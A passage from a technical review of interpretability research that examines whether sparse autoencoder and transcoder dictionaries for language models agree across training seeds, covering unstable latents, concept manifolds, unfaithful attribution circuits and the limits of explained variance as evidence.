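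Choi and colleagues varied how many concepts there were and how unevenly they occurred, and ordinary autoencoders did worse as either increased. Recovery also collapsed when all concepts were equally common, so rarity isn't the only reason. In the last row of the table above, each of the 12,288 concepts appeared in nearly 5,000 of the million inputs. The method that searched for codes throughout training recovered almost the whole dictionary from the same amount of data in every setting, so the data contained enough information and the autoencoders failed to extract it.

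For language models, the evidence linking rarity to disagreement between runs is mostly correlational, and how often a latent fires only partly predicts whether it also appears in other runs. Longer training increased agreement in several experiments, but it added both new text and more updates, so the increase could have come from more examples or from further optimisation. Repeated passes over a fixed set of text would add updates without adding examples. If they raised agreement as much as new text does, a shortage of examples would be an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

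## Are the latents that fail to reappear noise, or another description of the same structure?

In the main GPT-2 experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 10% of latents were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the other runs. These latents could be noise, meaning directions left over from the random starting weights that training never used. They could also be one of several ways to divide up a structure that every run represents. If they are noise, removing them should do no harm, and their directions should be unrelated across runs. If the runs divide the same structure differently, individual directions will differ, but together they should cover the same part of the activation space. None of the experiments below used transcoders, so applying their results to transcoders would be an inference.

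### Removing the unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of some latents to zero and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They then replaced GPT-2's real activations with this reconstruction and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. To compensate, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. One test removed *N* randomly chosen stable latents and the other removed 4*N* unstable latents, with ten random draws for each *N*. Removing the unstable latents still lowered explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on the next-token loss, while removing far fewer stable latents damaged both much more.

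The unstable latents fire less often than the stable ones, but four times as many were removed, so on average they account for about 1.6 times as many activations (4 × 0.18 against 0.44). The unstable latents therefore matter less per activation as well as per latent.

The result for explained variance is less informative than it looks, though. Suppose a latent with direction **d** and activation *z* drops out of a reconstruction whose error was **r**. The new squared error is

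$$\|\mathbf{r} + z\,\mathbf{d}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + 2z\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d} + z^2.$$

If the old error is roughly perpendicular to **d**, the squared error rises by about *z*². The drop in explained variance therefore mostly reflects how often and how strongly latents fire. Gerasimov and colleagues found that very large average activations are more common among stable latents. The next-token loss is better evidence because it depends on how GPT-2 uses the activations.

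Even so, a rare concept can be important and still have only a small effect on the average loss. If a latent fired on 0.18% of tokens, and removing it cut the probability of the correct token by a factor of 2.7 each time, the loss on those tokens would rise by 1 but the average loss would rise by only 0.0018. Matching the number of activations makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show whether a few unstable latents matter a great deal on the texts where they fire, which someone checking a model for a rare, dangerous behaviour would need to know.

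In their conference abstract, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend using stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter". This filter would keep most of what affects average predictions, but it would also discard any rare concept that the runs represent differently.

There is also some evidence that directions that rarely recur are not just noise. In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues started a dictionary from latents that had all reappeared in a fair share of runs (at least about 30% in the example they show) and trained it further. Some of the latents drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates. Since the training objective rewards reconstruction, this suggests that the less stable directions help with it.

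### Fragments of words

The two groups also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each latent, kept the descriptions that predicted its activity reasonably well, and counted certain words in them:

| Word in the description | Unstable latents | Latents that reappear in 5–10% of runs | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
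| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

Unstable latents typically have descriptions such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" or surnames that begin with "Hart". Descriptions of stable latents more often concern how words work in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The difference is consistent enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled descriptions as examples, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

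Many latents for word fragments are stable. Roughly 740 stable latents have "substring" in their description, compared with only about 400 unstable ones, because this count includes far more stable latents (6,547) than unstable ones (1,020). The middle column covers just 220 latents, but it suggests that descriptions change rapidly as latents reappear more often. Latents that reappear only slightly more often than the unstable ones have descriptions that mention phrases five times as often.

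The content of the unstable latents hints at why runs might differ. One fires on words that begin with "wa", "por", "po" or similar letters. This grouping looks arbitrary, and another run could easily produce a different one, because there are many ways to group word beginnings and little in training would favor one. But this is a guess from the descriptions, and testing it requires comparing the latents' directions.

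### A region that every run finds

Individual unstable directions differ between runs almost by definition. To see whether they have anything in common as a group, Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions the group fills. They put the decoder directions side by side in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on, which measure how far the group extends along a series of perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

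$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If the directions extend equally along *r* axes and not at all along the others, the effective rank is exactly *r*. If there are two singular values, 3 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.75, because the directions extend less along the second axis than the first.

GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. A larger group of directions tends to fill more of them, so the researchers compared groups of equal size:

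| Reappearance rate | Effective rank as a share of 768 | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.01 | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 0.05 | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 0.99 | 0.804 | 617 |

The unstable latents fill fewer dimensions than the stable ones, which counts against the explanation that they are debris left over from random starting directions. Random directions spread evenly over the whole space, so a group of them should fill about as many dimensions as the stable latents, or more.

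Gerasimov and colleagues next tested whether the unstable directions from different runs occupy the same dimensions. They took the *r* axes along which one run's unstable directions extend furthest, projected a second run's unstable directions onto them, and measured how much of their squared length remained. The first run's axes retained nearly as much as the second run's own axes did.

Good agreement between runs means little when *r* is as large as 498. A random subspace of *r* dimensions keeps a share of *r*/768 on average, so 498 random axes would keep 65%. The region has fewer dimensions than the stable latents span, but it still takes up well over half of the space.

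A second test is more convincing because it compares the unstable latents with others in the same dictionary. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score was about 0.73 when only latents that reappeared in no other run counted as unstable, and about 0.67 with a looser cut-off of 10% of runs. Labelling every latent as unstable would score only about 0.2. The classifier did almost as well on the dictionary from a different run, so whatever distinguishes the unstable directions is largely the same from run to run.

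The seed therefore seems to determine the individual directions but not the region they come from. This doesn't establish that GPT-2 uses the region as a unit, because the training procedure could produce the same region in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the region could come from the model itself, since earlier work found that the outputs of attention blocks concentrate in relatively few dimensions.

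### Twenty directions in a plane

To check whether crowding directions into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with a known dictionary:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} D \\ UV \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each row of *W* is a true direction in a space of *d* = 32 dimensions. The 80 rows of *D* point in general directions. The other 20 rows of *W* are combinations of two vectors, the rows of *V*, so they all lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of *k* = 8 rows of *W*. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on this data with several seeds.

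The autoencoders recovered the 80 ordinary directions almost perfectly and did so in nearly every run. The 20 directions crowded into the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, and the latents that represented them matched the true directions poorly. But as a group, these latents had a lower effective rank than the latents for the ordinary directions, and they spanned more similar subspaces across runs than expected by chance. The same difference between ordinary and crowded directions appeared with other values of *k* and with subspaces of other sizes.

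Suppose a data point contains two of the true directions in the plane, at angles of 0° and 40°. Their sum points at 20° and has a length of about 1.88. Latents at 0° and 40° reconstruct it exactly, and so do latents at 10° and 30°, or a single latent at 20°. Training penalizes a dictionary that does not cover the plane, because any part of the sum that the latents cannot reconstruct adds to the error. It penalizes a dictionary much less for covering the plane with directions other than the 20 true ones. An ordinary direction has no such substitutes, since no small group of other latents adds up to it.

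The true directions leave some trace in the data. If each data point contains eight different rows chosen at random, about 34% of the points contain exactly one direction from the plane, so that direction isn't mixed with others from the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and sorted what remained into 20 clusters. The centres of the clusters were much closer to the true directions than the learned latents were. The method works only because the number of true directions is known, but it shows that the data contained information that ordinary training didn't extract.

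When they put the improved directions into the dictionary, held them fixed and retrained the encoder, the explained variance did not improve. Gerasimov and colleagues' term "non-identifiable" is therefore a little too strong if it means that the data can't determine the right directions. It is more accurate to say that finding them barely improves the training objective. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similarly careful claim that, beyond reordering and rescaling, an approximate freedom of choice can remain within a group of latents that are active together.

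However, a free choice of angle in the plane can't fully explain the 25% figure. The matching threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46° between two latents. If another run had 20 latents spread around the plane, almost any direction in the plane would be within 46° of one of them, and the reappearance rate would be close to 1. Most of the learned latents must therefore point partly out of the plane. Perhaps a handful of latents are enough to cover the plane, and the surplus ones include components of the ordinary directions, mixed differently in each run.

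In a larger subspace, free choice of directions alone would be enough to explain why latents fail to reappear. Random directions in 450 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two runs could cover the same subspace and share almost no latents. This makes the explanation more plausible for GPT-2 than for the plane, but it also means that two runs share little structure if they have only a 450-dimensional subspace in common.

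Gerasimov and colleagues describe the toy model as evidence for one concrete mechanism, and they don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not how many of GPT-2's unstable latents it explains.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

A region of activation space may lack preferred directions because the concept it represents isn't a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multidimensional concept irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Location might split into independent parts, latitude and longitude, and a set of dog breeds might split into parts that don't occur together, because a dog usually has only one breed.

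Their best-known example is the days of the week. They grouped the latents of GPT-2 autoencoders by the similarity of their decoder directions, then reconstructed activations using one group at a time. In the reconstructions from one group, the seven days appeared in order around a circle. The months of the year also formed a circle, as did the years of the twentieth century.

Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, also use such a circle. Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. The models' answers therefore depend on the two-dimensional arrangement, which no single latent captures.

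Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the idea by modelling each activation as a sum of points from several manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces such as a circle for days or a helix for years. A concept with a single direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight line. They argue that different sets of latents can cover the same manifold equally well, so we should expect runs with different seeds to learn different latents, and this doesn't mean that one of the runs is wrong.

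Suppose the seven days are equally spaced around a circle centred on zero. A dictionary could have one latent for each day, with one active at a time. It could also have three latents 120° apart. Each day then lies between two neighbouring latents or on one of them, so one or two active latents can reconstruct it exactly. Rotating all three latents by the same angle introduces no error. If a TopK autoencoder can use two latents for the day of the week, its training loss is the same for all of these dictionaries. An L1 penalty would favour one latent per day, because the activations then always add up to 1, while with three latents the total can be as high as 2.

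A circle can't account for many latents without counterparts, though. If each run spaces four latents evenly around the circle, every latent is at most 45° from the nearest one in the other run. That is a cosine similarity of 0.707, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.7, and with more latents the largest gap is smaller. Two runs can differ more when the concepts fill more dimensions. If each run placed a dozen latents at random on a sphere in three dimensions, about one latent in seven would have no counterpart.

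### Covering a curve with latents

The number of latents a manifold receives depends on its shape. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As the number of latents increased from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoders divided the circle into smaller arcs, each with its own latents, and the loss kept falling slightly. A circle looks the same after any rotation, so the starting point of the arcs is arbitrary.

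These extra latents can leave fewer for other concepts. In a simulation with one common manifold and many rare one-dimensional concepts, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only about 3 million concepts, because dividing the manifold further reduced the loss more than representing another rare concept. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real autoencoders. When the toy data also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped subdividing the manifold early. Engels and colleagues found this kind of variation in GPT-2's weekday circle, whose radius changes with the intensity of the representation. But the data still look the same from every angle, so the choice of rotation remains arbitrary.

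Real dictionaries seem to use more latents for each manifold than a compact description would. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. A compact description would use about one latent per dimension of the space containing the manifold, such as two for a circle, but the explained variance kept rising well beyond that number. Many latents responded to overlapping stretches of a manifold, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. On the manifold of calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

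In their artificial data, dilution occurred when *k* was high and several redundant latents fired on each point. This might help explain why dictionaries agree less across seeds as *k* grows, but the experiment didn't include a comparison across seeds.

### Is the week really a circle?

The dictionary can be rotated freely only if the concept is continuous. If the model represents the days of the week only as seven separate points, a dictionary with one latent per day is the sparsest exact description, and no rotated version reconstructs them equally well with one active latent. Two runs with enough latents and a strict enough sparsity limit should then agree.

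The evidence now favours seven separate points, one for each day of the week. Engels and colleagues had already noticed that the days cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, although phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the representation a little towards the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between the days mean anything.

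In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved the representation of a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the representation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence was uncertain between two days, the representation stayed close to one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between them.

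Gupta and colleagues also changed the activations slightly at many points around the circle and measured the effect on later layers. The effect was smallest near the seven days and larger between them, as it would be if the model had seven distinct states. But part of this pattern comes from the model's predictions of the day names, and low sensitivity is not a fully reliable sign that the model uses a position. The experiments on clock time are stronger evidence because they don't depend on treating low sensitivity as such a sign.

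This weakens the standard example more than it weakens the general account. Days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues say that continuous concepts, such as colour, might behave differently. A dictionary may also be too small, or not sparse enough, to give each day its own latent, and then several descriptions remain possible. But an arrangement that looks like a circle doesn't by itself show that the directions within it are arbitrary.

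Bhalla and colleagues come closest to testing on a language model whether different dictionaries describe the same manifolds. They compared autoencoders by their decoder directions, their activations on random text, and their activations on inputs from a particular manifold. The decoder directions matched poorly and the activations on random text only slightly better, but the activations on inputs from individual manifolds matched closely. We would expect this if different latents describe the same underlying shape.

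However, good reconstruction guarantees some of that agreement. Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that reconstructs well must preserve the shape of the activations in some form, so any two good ones will share that shape. They also compared different architectures, which differ in more than their random seed. A more direct test would be to train one architecture with many seeds, take the latents that rarely reappear, and check whether they belong to the manifolds.

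## Do transcoders have the same problem?

Transcoders have the same problem. Two teams have retrained transcoders with new random seeds, and both found that the resulting dictionaries disagreed substantially, though the amount depended heavily on the training procedure. This disagreement matters more than it does for sparse autoencoders because researchers use transcoder latents to explain how a model arrives at its output, so different dictionaries can lead to different explanations.

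### From latents to a graph

To trace a circuit, researchers run a prompt through the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs and draw an attribution graph of how the active latents affect one another. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents at each layer and position, and the possible next tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the strength of the edge from a node *s* to a node *t* as the activation of *s* times a weight. For two latents, this gives

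$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \mathbf{e}_t^{\top} J\, \mathbf{d}_s,$$

where **d***ₛ* is the decoder direction of *s*, **e***ₜ* holds the encoder weights of *t*, and *J* describes how the model carries a small change from one place to the other. These strengths are exact, as Hanna and Ameisen explain, if the attention patterns and normalisation terms stay fixed. But they are exact for the network with transcoders in it. The graph describes the original model only if the transcoders compute their outputs in the same way as the MLPs.

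In a per-layer transcoder, a latent writes only to the output of the MLP that the transcoder imitates. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The reason for this design, according to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), is that when a concept persists through several layers, per-layer transcoders tend to learn a new version of it in each, which fills the graph with near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder can use a single latent instead.

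### Two transcoders for French legal text

Suppose *a* is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, *b* is 1 for legal text and 0 otherwise, and a layer outputs *a***u** + *b***v**. One transcoder has a latent for *a* that writes **u** and a latent for *b* that writes **v**. Another has three latents: ReLU(*a* − *b*) writes **u**, ReLU(*b* − *a*) writes **v**, and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) writes **u** + **v**. They give the same output on every possible input:

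| Text | *a*, *b* | First transcoder | Second transcoder's activations | Second transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| French only | 1, 0 | **u** | 1, 0, 0 | **u** |
| Legal only | 0, 1 | **v** | 0, 1, 0 | **v** |
| French and legal | 1, 1 | **u** + **v** | 0, 0, 1 | **u** + **v** |

The second transcoder never needs more than one active latent, so a training objective that rewards sparsity favours it, as with the coloured shapes.

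If most French text isn't legal text, a researcher who looks at the passages that activate ReLU(*a* − *b*) will probably call it the "French" latent. On French legal text, removing the "French" latent from the first transcoder reduces the output from **u** + **v** to **v**, but removing it from the second changes nothing, because the latent was already off. The researcher would conclude from the first transcoder that the layer uses the fact that the text is French, and from the second that it doesn't.

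The graphs differ too. Suppose **u** and **v** are perpendicular unit vectors, and a latent in the next layer reads the direction **u**. On French legal text, the first transcoder's graph has an edge of strength 1 from "French" to this latent. The second transcoder's graph has an edge of the same strength from "French legal text" and none from "French".

Removal experiments can also fail because removing a latent may change nothing even if the latent stands for something the model uses. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), removing a single latent from a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 latents had any effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other latents carry the same information.

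Interpretability scores can't tell us which of the two transcoders is right. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite a 2025 comparison by Paulo and colleagues in which transcoder latents scored higher than those of sparse autoencoders. But "French text that isn't legal" can predict when one latent fires as accurately as "French text" does for another, so both transcoders could get perfect scores. (Autoencoders with partly random weights also score well in Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but those experiments did not cover transcoders, and their figures may not carry over.)

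The two transcoders agree on all four inputs but are different functions. If *a* and *b* could both be ½, the first would output ½(**u** + **v**) and the second would output zero. Unusual inputs could therefore show which one matches the layer, even when ordinary text can't.

### Retraining with a new seed

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with *k* = 64 and only the seed differing within a pair. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. The percentages in the second and fourth columns follow from their counts:

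| Latents in the dictionary | Shared with the other run | Share of all activations from shared latents | Shared latents that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 30% | 29.6% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 20% | 24.9% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 13% | 21.6% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 8% | 20.4% | 62% |
| 1 million | 2% | 13.7% | 48% |

The fraction falls because the number of shared latents grows only from 9,800 to 22,000, much more slowly than the dictionary. At every dictionary size, about nine in ten latents that closely match a single MLP neuron recur, but among the rest, about 9% recur in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest.

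These figures may exaggerate the problem because the training was short. It used about 490 million tokens, compared with 8 billion in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment on sparse autoencoders, and many latents still resembled their random starting weights. In dictionaries with 262,000 latents, those that match no neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 between their final and initial encoder weights. If two latents each keep a similarity of 0.55 to unrelated starting points, the similarity between their encoders can't normally exceed about 0.7, however well the rest of their weights agree. The similarities to the starting weights were spread almost evenly over the whole range, so nearly half of these latents had little chance of passing the test.

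The training procedure also made a large difference. A JumpReLU transcoder from a second codebase had about 67,000 shared latents, compared with 21,000 for the TopK transcoder of the same dictionary size. Those 67,000 are about a third of the JumpReLU latents that fired on a sample of text. At most a fifth of the 67,000 match a neuron, whereas in most of the TopK transcoders the majority of shared latents do. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the shared JumpReLU latents that don't match a neuron.

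Transcoders do not appear to be less consistent than sparse autoencoders. Under similar settings, two TopK autoencoders with 262,000 latents, trained on the output of the same MLP, shared 4.8% of their latents, while the transcoders shared roughly 8%.

Transcoders trained from different starting weights can also reach the same loss with very different dictionaries, at least on the encoder side. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders near the directions of the model's neurons, training reached the same loss faster than from a random start. In the resulting dictionary, 92% of latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start.

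The second seed study used a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in another run:

| Training target | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs of the MLPs | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| The model's predictions | 0.44 | 0.35 |

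For comparison, untrained vectors from a different method in the same study scored about 0.13. The 0.81 is close to the figures for the better sparse autoencoders, but it comes from nearest-neighbour matching, the more lenient rule. As with the sparse autoencoders of Braun and colleagues, training on predictions alone made the runs agree much less. Cross-layer transcoders agreed less than per-layer ones under both targets, possibly because they allow more choice in which layer a latent reads from and which layers it writes to.

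Bushnaq and colleagues also found signs of feature splitting. In a per-layer transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% of latents had more than one match in a transcoder with about 32,000. They counted any decoder similarity above 0.5 as a match, which is a loose test, but the overall pattern was similar for cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, say that splitting doesn't appear in their transcoders by default.

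### Right output, wrong mechanism

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that the wrong dictionary is more dangerous in a transcoder than in a sparse autoencoder, because a transcoder can be readable and accurate on ordinary text and still compute its output differently from the model. His example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each input coordinate. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), two units per coordinate are enough, and a transcoder normally learns them. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, each with a 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this input and produced the whole output, while the latents for the three coordinates stopped firing on it. The layer has no special unit for that input. The transcoder learned one because the input was common and using one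 latent instead of three lowered the sparsity penalty.

Comparing Jacobians can detect such differences. A layer's Jacobian is a matrix that shows how a small change in each input would change each output. On French legal text, the layer's Jacobian has the columns **u** and **v**, while the second transcoder's one active latent gives a matrix with **u** + **v** in both columns. Treated as vectors, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.71. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the Jacobians, the extra latent disappeared, though some of the other latents remained slightly wrong. He describes the work as very preliminary.

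The match is much worse on a real model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the MLP and a public Gemma Scope transcoder had a similarity of about 0.3. The latents that match single neurons reached 0.3 on their own, and all the others together reached only about 0.05. In the late layers of three Gemma models, the MLP reduced to its most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than a transcoder with the same number of active latents.

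This is good evidence that these transcoders don't reproduce the MLP's local behaviour, but the test favours neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. Olah also argues that a perfect match would be the wrong goal. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian includes those neurons' side effects, which a clean description of the concept should leave out. The comparison also covers only very small changes to the input, so it doesn't test what happens when a researcher removes a whole latent.

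Bushnaq and colleagues tested for a different kind of mismatch in transcoders trained on the model's predictions. They trained one group on the original model's activations and another on activations that earlier transcoders had altered. When tested on the kind of activations they were trained on, the best per-layer transcoders raised the model's loss by only 0.18 in the first group and 0.32 in the second. When tested on the other kind, the increases were about 2.9 to 3.5 for the first group and 1.6 to 2.2 for the second. The second group had evidently learned to correct the errors of earlier transcoders, which the original MLPs have no reason to do.

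### Different graphs for the same behaviour

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a hand-built network that takes two pairs of binary inputs and decides whether the two inputs differ in both pairs. Its first layer checks each pair and its second layer combines the results. According to a LessWrong post on the same experiments, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its eight working latents, all in the first layer, formed a lookup table from the inputs directly to the answer. But the network can't compute the answer without the second layer's only neuron, so the skipped step is essential.

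The training objective encourages the shortcut because an active latent can write to more layers with little or no added penalty. TopK adds none. Other versions penalise the combined length of a latent's decoder directions, so writing equally to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one, whereas using four separate latents would incur four times the penalty. Per-layer transcoders can't learn this shortcut because their first-layer latents can't write to the second MLP's output.

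For real models, the evidence is less direct. The post compares graphs from a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. In the per-layer graphs, all layers contributed about equally to the most likely next token. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers. At least one set of graphs must be misleading about where in the model the computation happens. But different teams trained the two transcoders, so the difference may not come entirely from using per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. The true circuit is also unknown.

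One reader of the post objected that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. A reply defending the post was that two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently, as two methods of multiplication do. The objection seems right to me for someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour, but less convincing for someone who wants to know whether the model worked out an answer in steps or looked it up, because the lookup table above would lead them to the wrong conclusion.

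No published experiment seems to retrain a transcoder with several seeds and compare the resulting attribution graphs. The seed studies compare dictionaries, but two very different dictionaries could still produce graphs that support the same broad explanation. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares graphs built from neurons with graphs built from transcoder latents on one task, and leaves a systematic comparison to future work.

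Published circuits often refer to individual latents. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models store and retrieve facts for an AI agent, using one set of transcoders per model. In the 8B model, they identified a cluster around latent 145,627 of layer 34. A transcoder from another training run might have no latent that closely matches this one. More broadly, they found that the circuits for deciding what to do with a memory appear in smaller models than the circuits for extracting the facts. They found the same order in Gemma 3, with separately trained transcoders. This suggests that a coarse conclusion can hold when the transcoders change, although the language model changed too.

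## Why does good reconstruction not show that the right concepts were found?

A high explained variance does not show that a dictionary contains the right concepts, because it measures only how closely the reconstruction matches each activation vector. The reconstruction is a sum of the active latents' contributions, and different contributions can add up to the same sum. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct every input identically, and get the same score, even if their latents stand for different concepts. For the coloured shapes, a dictionary with six latents for the separate colours and shapes has an explained variance of 1, and so does a dictionary with nine latents for the combinations.

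Good reconstruction doesn't show that the right concepts were found even when the codes must also be sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that an infinitely large dictionary could have a latent in every direction, and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input. We would learn nothing about the model from such a dictionary, even though it would have the best possible explained variance and the lowest useful L0.

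The same argument applies to transcoders, whose error measures the difference between the MLP's output and a sum of latent contributions. The two transcoders for French legal text had identical outputs on all four kinds of text, so no score based on those outputs could distinguish them. However, the experiments that compare reconstruction with recovery of known concepts all use sparse autoencoders.

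### Rare concepts hardly count

Suppose a concept is present on a fraction *p* of tokens, independently of all others, and always adds a vector of length *a*. It contributes

$$p(1-p)\,a^2$$

to the total variance of the activations. For a concept on one token in 100, this is 0.0099*a*². For a concept of equal strength on one token in 100,000, it is about 0.00001*a*², a thousandth as much. The rare concept would have to be over 30 times as strong to make up the difference.

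If the common concept accounts for 0.1% of the variance, the rare one accounts for 0.0001%. Papers report explained variance to two or three decimal places, so a dictionary that misses the rare concept gets the same published score as one that captures it. Missing a thousand such concepts would lower explained variance only as much as missing one common concept.

The training loss contains the same squared error, so training also gives little reward for finding rare concepts. The simplified loss of Tang and colleagues multiplies the error on each concept by the probability that the concept occurs alone and by its average squared strength.

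### An experiment with 3,200 known directions

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test how well autoencoders can reconstruct their inputs without recovering the directions those inputs were built from. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them, with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and gave each one the correct number of latents and the correct L0. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct the data several times, using larger and larger portions of its dictionary.

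In the first setting, TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions. BatchTopK had an explained variance of about 0.67, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost nothing. Rarity can't explain these failures, because every concept appeared in about 0.6% of the data points.

Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions. They didn't test this, and it is surprising that applying the limit to each input rather than to a batch would make such a large difference.

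In the second setting, the concepts' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 6% of data points down to 3 per million. All four autoencoders now had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that autoencoders can reconstruct the data equally well and still differ widely in how many of the concepts they find.

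Almost all the concepts that the autoencoders found were among the most common, as the variance formula predicts. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of concepts account for nearly 60% of the variance, and the rarer half account for less than 1%.

### Is 0.71 a high score?

One objection is that 0.71 isn't very good, since the same team's BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries reached 0.85 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Perhaps the right concepts would appear if the error were closer to zero.

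Some of the evidence supports this. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on a larger set of artificial data, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduced in *SynthSAEBench*. The last column below is the average cosine similarity between true directions and their closest matches:

| Architecture | Target L0 | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
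| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Recovery generally falls as explained variance falls, so explained variance is somewhat informative here. But an explained variance of 0.89, which would look respectable on a language model, corresponds to a recovery of about 0.5 in this table. Unrelated random directions would score roughly 0.15. The second and third rows differ by only 0.006 in explained variance, but by 0.155 in recovery.

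Recovery is also not guaranteed to become perfect as the error approaches zero. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues links low error to near-identifiability only if the dictionary and the data meet several further conditions. When L0 is too low, lower error can even accompany worse recovery. In the experiment with 50 correlated concepts, a dictionary of mixtures had a lower error than the true directions.

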